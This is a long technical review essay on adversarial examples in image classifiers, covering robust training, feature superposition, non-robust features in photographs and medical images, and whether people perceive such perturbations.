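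Small networks do much worse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a ResNet-18 with a fast form of robust training. Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 models under this cap averaged 87.5% on them, about 12 points below the best standard model and 7.6 points below standard models of the same or a similar design. This gap would be expected if robust training makes networks give up predictive patterns, although other effects of the training may contribute.

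Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how accuracy under attack grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. Their curves level off near 90%. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best network. The pictures they got wrong had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. So a cap of 8 sometimes permits changes that people find relevant, and a network that kept the original label for all of those pictures would be wrong by human standards. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced processors.

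The limit also doesn't apply to pictures that aren't close to a training photograph. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined such pictures in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using robust networks trained on ImageNet. The most robust network kept 62.3% accuracy with a cap of 4. The researchers searched an image generator's output for pictures that one robust network confidently put in one class and another network put in a different class. They collected 1,008 and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

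Each of the four networks matched participants' choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50% because the two networks gave opposite answers to every picture. One network could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0–86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous.

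A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time and with one another 67.2% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks that were more accurate under attack did not match people significantly better. Robust networks can therefore share a rule about small changes and still have quite different decision boundaries elsewhere.

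Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied images even less like photographs. They started with random noise and altered it until a network was at least 90% confident that it belonged to a given class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. Across 18 networks, those whose images varied in fewer dimensions were more robust, but even the most robust network's images varied in far more dimensions than photographs.

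The same pattern appears in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions instead of fixed labels. At CLIP's full picture size, inputs that strongly matched a caption varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a caption of random letters gave a similar result. The comparison probably exaggerates how much CLIP differs from people, because people would also accept drawings and other pictures of cats that no set of photographs includes. But it suggests that accepting a vast range of meaningless inputs is not specific to networks trained on class labels, even if the particular patterns a network relies on are specific to that training.

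### Do different networks converge?

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they get larger and better, even when they are trained on different data or different media, such as pictures and text. If so, some features might not depend on the learner.

The evidence comes from comparing networks' internal activity on the same set of inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when nothing is shared. Suppose two networks describe each of n inputs with d₁ and d₂ numbers, all with mean 0 and variance 1 and all unrelated. One would expect the covariances between the two descriptions to be close to zero. But the sum of their squares averages

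d₁·d₂ / (n − 1)

which grows with the width of the networks. Researchers often also compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep networks because they offer more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that its activity no longer corresponded to the other's, and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs they treated as most alike, called neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Neighbour overlap is less prone to inflation. If each input has 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs, unrelated networks share only 1% of them on average.

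Later papers disagree about how far networks agree. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the overall arrangement of inputs, but weakens as the test requires distances to match more closely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar activity doesn't establish what that activity represents, because networks could agree by all learning the same spurious correlation. It suggests looking at what a representation does in a task.

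Comparisons on natural inputs also cannot separate a robust feature from the non-robust twin described earlier, because the two have the same value on every stored photograph. That twin is artificial, but Li and colleagues' results show a similar split in practice. Networks trained by different methods all learned to separate the classes in natural photographs, but attacks on one seldom fooled another. To tell whether two networks rely on the same features, researchers therefore need to change the pictures as well as compare the networks' responses to them.

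## Interference between features inside the network

A network's vulnerability may also come from the way it stores what it has learned. Researchers who study how networks work internally often find signs of superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has dimensions. The stored properties then overlap, and an attacker can change the network's answer by adding up many small overlaps. If this is the main cause of adversarial examples, a network could be easy to fool even if people also use every property it represents.

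In this line of work, a feature is a property that a network represents as a direction in a layer's activation space. It doesn't have to predict the label, unlike a useful feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

### How features leak into one another

Suppose a layer represents feature i by a direction vᵢ of length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present in the input. The layer's activity is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength:

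h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

To read out feature j, later parts of the network take the inner product of h with vⱼ, which gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

Feature i leaks into the readout of feature j in proportion to the inner product of their directions. The leak is zero if the directions are at right angles, but a layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions that are all at right angles to each other.

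*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with three feature directions in two dimensions, which can be labelled dog (1, 0), cat (0, 1) and ship (0.71, −0.71). A picture with 0.8 of dog, 1 of cat and no ship gives the activity (0.8, 1). The readouts are 0.8 for dog, 1 for cat and −0.14 for ship, so the network correctly classifies the picture as a cat. If an attacker adds 0.2 of ship, the activity becomes (0.94, 0.86), and the readouts become 0.94 for dog, 0.86 for cat and 0.06 for ship. The network then classifies the picture as a dog, although cat is still its strongest feature.

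The most efficient attack from class s to class t changes each feature i in proportion to vᵢ · (vₜ − vₛ). From cat to dog, this product is 1 for dog, −1 for cat and 1.41 for ship, so the attacker gains most by changing the ship feature, even though it seems irrelevant. If the ship direction were (0.71, 0.71) instead, it would contribute equally to dog and cat, and the attacker would not change it.

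When a layer represents many features, small changes to each can add up to a large change in another feature's readout. If a layer has 20 dimensions and represents 100 features, the root-mean-square overlap between their directions is at least 0.2, however they are arranged. Suppose every other feature overlaps with the target by 0.2 or −0.2, and readouts below 0.7 have no effect. In an ordinary input with three other features present at strength 1, the overlaps add at most 0.6 to the target's readout, which is below the threshold. An attacker who changes each of the other 99 features by only 0.05, in whichever direction raises the target's readout, adds 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by about 0.1. Superposition works on ordinary inputs because few features are present at once, but an attacker can change many features together.

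### Changing the overlap in toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. When the features were rarer in the inputs, the networks stored more of them per dimension, and their vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled. The researchers were reluctant to guess how much superposition explains the vulnerability of practical networks.

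Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took the idea much further. Their toy models compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with h = Wx

The columns of W are the feature directions, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a negative b suppresses small amounts of interference. They trained 30 models, varying the share of features present in an input from 100% down to 10%, and attacked each with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where models arranged features in opposite pairs, which ReLU can keep from interfering with each other.

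Making features rarer also changes the inputs that the attacker starts from, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should, if anything, have made the models with more superposition look more robust. They also ran the experiment in the other direction by training models on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. When features were equally rare, these robust models stored fewer features per dimension than standard models, and in the pair they examined closely, the standard model had about twice as much overlap as the robust one. Robust models were often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the directions matters too.

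Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task in which they could compute the right answer after any attack. Each class has its own inputs, and the right label is the class whose inputs have the largest total. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the feature directions settled at right angles, and the team found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. In narrower networks, the perturbations found by attacks closely matched the direction the formula predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.92–0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.

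Results on the same task offer another explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs for different classes were independent, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently and only 5% of attacks transferred, but 98% transferred when strong correlations between inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. Separately trained networks can therefore share a weakness because the data made their directions overlap in similar ways, even if the perturbation contains no pattern that predicts the target class.

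### Tests in full-sized networks

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could test only whether robust training reduces it. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active units chosen from a large set. Gorton and Lewis reasoned that activity with more superposition should be harder to rebuild. For ResNet18s trained on ImageNet, autoencoders with the same number of active units made smaller errors on robust networks than on standard ones.

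They could think of no other explanation for the smaller errors, but robust training might simplify a network's activity in ways unrelated to overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that such confounds remain untested. Attacked pictures also activated more autoencoder units than clean ones (351 against 126 in the network's last stage), as one would expect if attacks exploit many leaks at once. But a weaker, single-step attack activated only 128, and any unusual activity might activate extra units.

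The proxy gives a similar result for language. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, with and without attacks on its internal representation of words. The autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower for the model trained with attacks, and 26% fewer autoencoder features were active on a test of grammatical reasoning. The drop in error is small and may be confounded in the same ways as the ResNet18 result.

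A different measure gives conflicting results. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate the share pᵢ of an autoencoder's total activity that goes to each unit, and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four units have equal shares of the activity, F is 4. If one unit has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

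Robust training lowered F by up to 60% in small networks that had to separate ten classes, but raised it to as much as double when there were two. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it has to drop some. If so, a network can become more robust while its superposition increases. But F measures how evenly activity is spread across units and does not account for the angles between their directions, so it could rise even if the harmful overlaps do not grow.

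Even where robust training does reduce superposition, this may be a side effect of the network storing fewer features, which leaves less overlap between them. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated Gorton and Lewis's toy experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The robust models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of rarity tested. This would fit Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which robust training makes networks give up fragile features. However, the set-up almost guaranteed the result, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2 and the attack, scaled to inputs dominated by features of up to 6, was several times larger.

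In the most direct test in image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network, and varied the layer's width. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between class directions, and the attacks could change each colour value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The match column gives the correlation between an attack's effects on the classes it didn't target and the effects predicted from the overlaps.

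| Width | Overlap | Match | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In the narrowest networks, attacks affected the other classes much as the overlaps between class directions predict. Some of this match follows from arithmetic. Each class score is an inner product with the layer's activity, so any attack that moves the activity from one class direction towards another must change the remaining scores according to how much their directions overlap with those two. The match shows how an attack spreads through the last layer, but the attack might have succeeded without the overlap.

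The last column is harder to explain if overlap between classes is the main cause. Overlap fell by a factor of five, yet accuracy under attack hardly changed. Among pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that low capacity does not explain the vulnerability, and they claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not necessary. Features could still interfere in earlier layers, where the researchers did not control the overlap.

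### Common and still a bug

In 2023 a researcher reviewed seven lines of evidence on an online forum. The researcher's headline claim was that adversarial examples are definitely features, but the detailed assessment was closer to "mostly". The researcher gave most weight to the relabelling experiment, and added that the bugs Nakkiran found appear only when an attacker deliberately looks for perturbations that don't transfer. Networks that store more features in superposition might be more vulnerable simply because the attacker has more features to exploit. The researcher also cited evidence that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones, even though superposition should be worse in narrow layers.

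A commenter replied that narrow layers need not mean more superposition if two networks learn the same features with the same total number of neurons. The commenter also argued that superposition makes it plausible that adversarial examples are bugs despite being very common, even in larger networks. Larger networks have more dimensions, but they may also learn more features to fill them.

Interference between features is a good answer to the argument that attacks must exploit real features because attacks are so common. Leaks between features can be a by-product of efficient storage in every network of a certain kind, and the leaking feature need not predict the class it leaks into. This answer does not address the relabelling experiment.

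### Can interference explain the relabelling result?

Gorton and Lewis propose that the second network can learn from attacks because the attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". A circuit is a group of connected units that carries out some computation. Gorton and Lewis did not test this explanation.

The proposal works only if the leaks come from features that go with the label in ordinary photographs. Suppose the first network's "cat" readout picks up leaks from fur and whiskers. A perturbation towards "cat" then adds faint traces of both, and a second network can learn to connect those traces with the label, which will help it recognise real cats. If the leaks come from masts and propellers instead, the second network will learn a connection that is useless for ordinary photographs.

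Stevinson and colleagues' experiments give some support to each possibility. In their image classifiers, classes that look alike, such as cat and dog, tended to have overlapping directions. But in one version of their synthetic task, features that often occurred together ended up at right angles, so interference would come from features that seldom occur with the target.

The shifted set is also hard to explain by interference alone, because a faint trace of fur could not have outweighed a plainly visible ship. The perturbations in that set must therefore have reversed useful, non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Interference may explain why the first network was so sensitive to those features, but the data must still contain predictive patterns.

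The synthetic task would be a good place to test the proposal because the researchers choose which features occur together. They could relabel the attacked inputs, train a second network on them, and see whether that network learns the true classes only when the overlaps follow real correlations. Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer in this task but did not report a retraining experiment.

### The right property, read out imprecisely

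In the example with three directions, the network represents dog, cat and ship, the properties its trainers intended. It also classifies a picture of a cat as "dog" when someone adds a small amount of the ship feature. The network still tracks dogs rather than a mixture of dogs and ships. An intervention would show that the "dog" output depends on the ship feature, but this is because the ship feature occasionally interferes with the dog feature.

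A classifier can therefore be sensitive in strange ways without tracking a strange property. Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature's robustness as depending on the data and the attacker's limit. Stevinson and colleagues add that it depends on how the network stores the feature. The same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the label, and fragile in one that doesn't.

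*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reports a result that fits this reading. The paper trained classifiers to read the class from each layer of a network, then attacked the network's final answer. The classifiers at the early and middle layers usually still gave the original class, and the target class became likely only in the last few layers. So the information needed for the right answer was still inside the network when it gave the wrong one. But a classifier's success at a layer doesn't show that the network uses that information, and the last layers might be responding to a non-robust feature that the earlier classifiers ignore. Attacks aimed at a middle layer also fooled the classifier there while leaving the early and late ones mostly unaffected, so the vulnerability isn't limited to the final layers.

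Kripke's sceptic would ask why the readout counts as an imprecise measure of "dog" when it could equally be a perfectly precise measure of "dog plus 0.71 times ship". In the toy models, the ship term is there because the network had too few dimensions. The researchers chose the features themselves, and the same training produced readouts without interference when they gave the network enough dimensions. For a photograph classifier, nobody has a list of the true features to compare the readouts with. Widening the last layer of the vision transformers removed most of the overlap between classes but did not make the models robust.

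## Non-robust features in unaltered photographs and medical images

Predictive patterns are rarely perfect, so in some untouched photographs a non-robust feature may point to one class and the visible subject to another. In the earlier example with two measurements, the faint one gave the wrong label 2% of the time without any attack. The quus example is different, because someone who never adds numbers of 57 or more could follow quus all their life without giving an unexpected answer. Non-robust features would be similar if a fragile pattern and the visible bird always occurred together in ordinary photographs. A network could then rely on either, and the difference would matter only after an attacker separated them.

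### Learning from fine detail alone

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency waves carry large areas of light and colour, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. A filter removes the waves in one frequency range and keeps the rest.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet photographs. Networks classified over 50% of the pictures correctly when only fine detail remained, although people could see almost nothing in them. Accuracy was still over 30% when only the coarsest variation remained and the pictures were blobs of colour. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so guessing would score about 0.1%.

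No trained network helped make these pictures, so Wallace's objection that a second network learns from the first doesn't apply. Fine detail in ordinary photographs predicts the label. But these networks had only fine detail to learn from, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary network uses it. Also, not all fine detail is fragile or invisible, since sharp edges are partly made of high-frequency waves.

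Yin and colleagues argue that networks fail on altered pictures because training doesn't penalize reliance on easily spoiled patterns. On this view, adversarial perturbations are one case of a wider problem, since fog or a blurred lens can also spoil a pattern. Robust training solves only part of the problem because it changes which cues a network relies on, but not necessarily to the intended ones. On CIFAR-10, it made a network less sensitive to changes in fine detail but more sensitive to the lowest-frequency changes, which vary gradually across the picture. Accuracy on pictures with the most severe contrast change fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

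In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time from pictures to find out what ordinary networks rely on. When they smoothed away texture but kept the main edges, a standard ResNet-50 retained 80% of its original accuracy and people retained 98%. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, the network retained only 28% and people 76%. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure retained 87% after smoothing and 62% after shuffling. These networks seem to depend more on the shapes of small parts than on fine texture. However, most of the pictures were ones a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and fine detail may matter more for pictures classified with less confidence.

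### Photographs that only one network gets right

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary photographs in which fragile cues mislead a network. In work from October 2026, they ran two ResNet-50s on 50,000 ImageNet test photographs. One network had standard training, and the other had robust training against image changes with a total distance of at most 1.

| Which network is right | Photographs | Share |
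|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Only the standard one | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Only the robust one | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.6% |

Zhang and colleagues think that non-robust features account for the standard network's 5,002 extra successes and cause its errors on the 2,140 photographs that only the robust network gets right. They call the features that cause these errors natural jammers.

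They tested this by filtering out fine detail and running the standard network again. The filter keeps only waves within a chosen radius, so a smaller radius removes more detail. At a radius of 30, the standard network's accuracy on the photographs that only it had got right fell from 100% to 23.7%. At a radius of 50, its accuracy on the photographs that only the robust network had got right rose from 0% to 31.8%. Because the radii differ, these figures can't be compared as the loss and gain from a single change.

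A better comparison uses the photographs that both networks had classified correctly. At a radius of 50, the standard network's accuracy on them fell to 85.1%. The filter therefore made the network misclassify about 4,900 of these photographs, while it corrected the network's answers on about 680 of the 2,140. Fine detail seems to help the standard network much more often than it misleads the network, although some of the drop in accuracy may be because the network had never trained on filtered pictures.

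Zhang and colleagues also took the fine detail from photographs that only the robust network had classified correctly and combined it with the coarse, low-frequency content of photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the combined image the same wrong label it had given the source of the fine detail in only 0.17% of cases. When they reassembled a photograph from its own parts, the original error returned 99.9% of the time, so the procedure itself did not destroy the effect. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the rest of its own picture. But the photographs that received the detail were clear enough for both networks to classify correctly. Detail that tips a doubtful photograph into the wrong class could easily fail to change the label of a clear one, even if it carries some evidence for that class wherever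 it appears.

### How often any two networks disagree

Two networks with identical training also make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did not compare two standard networks, but *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) had already compared a standard ResNet-50 with many other networks on ImageNet. It counted the test pictures that only one network in each pair classified correctly. The table adds the figure for Zhang and colleagues' pair.

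| Network compared with a standard ResNet-50 | Only one is right |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with different starting parameters | 8.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0, another design | 11.4% |
| SimCLR, trained by contrastive learning | 12.8% |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Zhang and colleagues) | 14.3% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 14.7% |
| A version of CLIP | 16.9% |

The robust ResNet-50 in the first row was right on 4.3% of pictures that the standard one got wrong. The two were about equally accurate, so the standard network was right on about as many that the robust one got wrong. Retraining the standard network would have corrected about as many of its errors as the robust network did. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) found that two ResNet-152s with different starting parameters disagreed even more, on 10.4% of pictures.

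The larger group, the 10% that only the standard network got right, doesn't provide separate evidence, because it must exceed the smaller group by the difference in accuracy between the networks, here 5.7 percentage points. Total disagreement, at 14.3%, is more informative. It is well above the figure for retraining and close to the figure for switching to a vision transformer. Some of the excess comes from the robust network's lower accuracy, since Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues kept the networks they compared within a narrow range of accuracy. Robust training probably changes which photographs a network gets right, but the 2,140 photographs can't all be cases where non-robust features misled the standard network.

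The filter results have a related problem. Accuracy on photographs chosen because a network misclassified them starts at zero, so no change to the pictures can lower it. Suppose a network has a 50% chance of classifying each of 4,000 photographs correctly, and any slight change to a photograph gives a new, independent result with the same odds. The network will misclassify about 2,000 at first. Slightly changing all the photographs will correct about 1,000 of those errors and introduce about 1,000 new ones, even though no cue was misleading the network.

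Zhang and colleagues' cropping results look much like this. They trimmed 2% from the edges of every photograph, restored the original size and sorted the photographs again. Of the 2,140 that only the robust network had got right, 738 left the group, while 873 others joined it. Zhang and colleagues say that failures move from one photograph to another without becoming rarer, which the coin tosses would also produce. Accuracy on the original group also recovered somewhat when they painted over a 2% border, which leaves the fine detail everywhere else intact. So the recovery after filtering isn't good evidence that fine detail had caused the errors. The fall to 23.7% is open to a similar doubt, because accuracy on that group could only go down.

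A fairer test would repeat the sorting with a second standard network in place of the robust one, then apply the same filter. If non-robust features cause the errors, filtering should correct a larger share of the errors the robust network avoids than of those the second standard network avoids.

Testing networks on different kinds of pictures gives clearer evidence that the same cue can both help and mislead. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on particular frequency patterns, most of which correspond to textures. Networks that relied on these patterns could do well on new test sets that largely preserved texture, but the patterns hurt performance on artistic renditions of the same kinds of object.

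Removing fine detail can also make a network's mistakes more like people's. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred pictures before showing them to a version of CLIP. They measured how consistently the network and people made errors on the same pictures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Blurring raised the score from 0.28 to 0.37, while people compared with one another scored 0.43. It also lowered the network's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. Some of the gain may come from that match, because two observers with very different accuracy can't make all the same mistakes. Most of the pictures were also distorted, and people saw them for only a fifth of a second, so the result may not hold for ordinary photographs viewed for longer.

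### Medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (April 2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment, using random labels, on five sets of 32-by-32-pixel medical images: colon tissue under a microscope, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasounds. The perturbations changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

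The networks trained on the relabelled pictures did well above chance on unaltered test pictures in all five sets. They scored 59.2% on colon tissue, where guessing among nine classes gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Both figures average the accuracy for each class, so always choosing the most common class would do no better than guessing. Goh found leakage of robust features with random labels, so the claim by Mouton and colleagues that the networks must have used non-robust features alone is too strong.

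Mouton and colleagues also compared standard and robust training on the original pictures, testing both kinds of network on ordinary pictures and on versions corrupted by noise, blur, compression or contrast changes. The table shows the results for two of the sets.

| Pictures | Training | Ordinary | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | Standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Colon tissue | Robust | 76.1% | 45.8% |
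| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Robust | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Standard training did better on ordinary images in every dataset, and robust training did better on corrupted images in every dataset except chest X-rays. Networks trained only on the relabelled images fell to just above chance on most corrupted datasets, but still did well on corrupted chest X-rays. So non-robust features can sometimes remain predictive when images are corrupted.

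Something other than non-robust features may explain the drop on corrupted pictures. Robust training makes networks more tolerant of noise and many kinds of blur, whatever cues they use. Corruptions that alter visible colour could also reduce accuracy, since Burgert and colleagues found that removing colour greatly reduced it on most of the medical sets they tested.

The corruptions are also artificial, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test on independently collected pictures. The colon-tissue set partly addresses this. *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* reports that its training pictures come from 86 slides and its test pictures from 25 slides belonging to another study. The score of 59.2% therefore reflects a cue that works beyond the training slides. But one biobank supplied all the test slides and some of the training slides, so the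 cue could still depend on how its laboratories process tissue. *STARC-9* (2025) also reports compression artefacts in the collection that the training pictures came from.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone, which experts are not thought able to do. The networks succeeded across different hospitals, patient populations and types of scan. The researchers could not identify the cue the networks used, so it is unknown whether a small perturbation could reverse it.

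### One rival property or many

If a single rival property explained the standard network's errors on ordinary photographs, different networks should make those errors on the same photographs. Zhang and colleagues compared groups of photographs that a robust network classified correctly and a standard network did not. They measured the overlap between two groups by dividing the number of photographs in both by the number in either. When they changed only the limit used in robust training, the overlap was 0.40–0.47, but some overlap was more likely because both groups came from the same standard network's errors. When they changed the architecture, and so both networks, the overlap was usually below 0.15. Two random groups of this size would overlap by about 0.02, so the photographs matter somewhat, but the networks matter more.

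*Beyond accuracy* (2020) concluded from shared errors that networks with different architectures use fairly similar strategies. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues offered another explanation for these errors in *Trivial or impossible* (2021). They compared 11 very different networks, including a robust ResNet-50 and CLIP. All or nearly all of the networks got the same 46.0% of ImageNet test pictures right and the same 11.5% wrong. When the researchers removed these pictures, many pairs of networks agreed about as often as chance would predict. In a separate test, people could tell which of two pictures was easy for networks 81% of the time, so people can see much of what makes a picture easy or hard for networks.

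Even so, separately trained networks must share many non-robust features, since attacks transfer between them and networks of several designs can learn from the same relabelled set. Goh's ensembles suggest how both findings can be true. Two networks may use many of the same weak patterns but weight them differently. They would then agree on clear pictures, where most of the evidence favours one label, but often disagree on doubtful ones, where small differences in weight decide the label. An attack shifts many of the shared patterns in the same direction, so it can fool both networks.

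The rival to "bird" would then be a weighted sum of many weak cues, most of them helpful on most photographs, with weights that change whenever someone retrains the network. This would make it quite unlike quus, a single rule that Kripke could state in two lines.

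## Whether people can perceive the features

Writers who argue that networks track a rival property usually assume that people cannot perceive it. Zhang and colleagues describe non-robust features as "highly predictive yet imperceptible to humans", and Mouton and colleagues describe them as "generally not recognizable, or interpretable, by humans". Buckner writes that people "for whatever reason cannot recognize them". The formal definition doesn't imply any of this, because it refers only to labels, averages and allowed perturbations, so only experiments on people can show whether they perceive the features.

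"Imperceptible" combines three separate claims: that people can't tell the altered picture from the original, that the alteration doesn't affect their judgement of what the picture shows, and that they wouldn't use the pattern to classify things even if someone pointed it out. One of these can be true when another is false. Film grain is easy to see but doesn't make people mistake a dog for a cat, while a change too faint to notice might still tip a close decision.

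### Telling the pictures apart

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each one had been perturbed. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and the others with each colour value changed by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8. People missed almost all the changes at a limit of 1, but spotted most of them at 4 and over 80% at 8, the usual limit in benchmarks. They had seen examples beforehand, so someone shown a single picture without warning would probably notice less.

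The changes in the relabelled sets of Ilyas and colleagues would come to about two steps per colour value if spread evenly, a size that people in this study found hard to spot. The panda's perturbation was smaller still, too small for a standard image file to store, so it wouldn't appear on a screen. People miss such a change because of the limits of eyes and screens, so their missing it is little evidence of how they classify animals.

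### Swaying a quick judgement

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether attacks on networks also influence people who see a picture only briefly. They made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, and gave some of the networks an extra layer that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does. Then 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32, four times the usual cap, and were large enough to notice.

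As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down. Upright perturbations fooled two other networks 57–89% of the time, but flipped ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People also made more mistakes with the upright version. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. Their first experiment has the same number of participants for each pair of classes as the earlier study, so it is apparently the same data, not a replication.

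In another condition, with changes of 40, the picture showed something that fit neither label, such as an airplane. People still chose the perturbation's target label more often than chance, which a general loss of picture quality can't explain.

Elsayed and colleagues reported that people with unlimited time were not fooled, and suggested that feedback connections in the brain might protect them. But when Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, people made errors on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers warn that changes as large as theirs may simply hide part of the animal. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) compared which pictures are hard for people and for networks, and concluded that the differences arise early. If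 so, slow feedback can't account for the whole gap.

### Slight changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran experiments with caps of 2, 4, 8 and 16. People saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and picked the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same subject, so people couldn't use it to choose between them.

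In one experiment, with 389 people, the perturbations made a picture more or less like its own class. People picked the version that the networks scored higher for that class about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In another, 396 people compared a perturbation towards a new class with its mirror image, and they picked the version that the networks scored higher for that class about 56% of the time. These results might not show that people perceive the features, because the perturbation may have sharpened the picture in the first experiment, and it distorted the picture more visibly than its mirror image did in the second.

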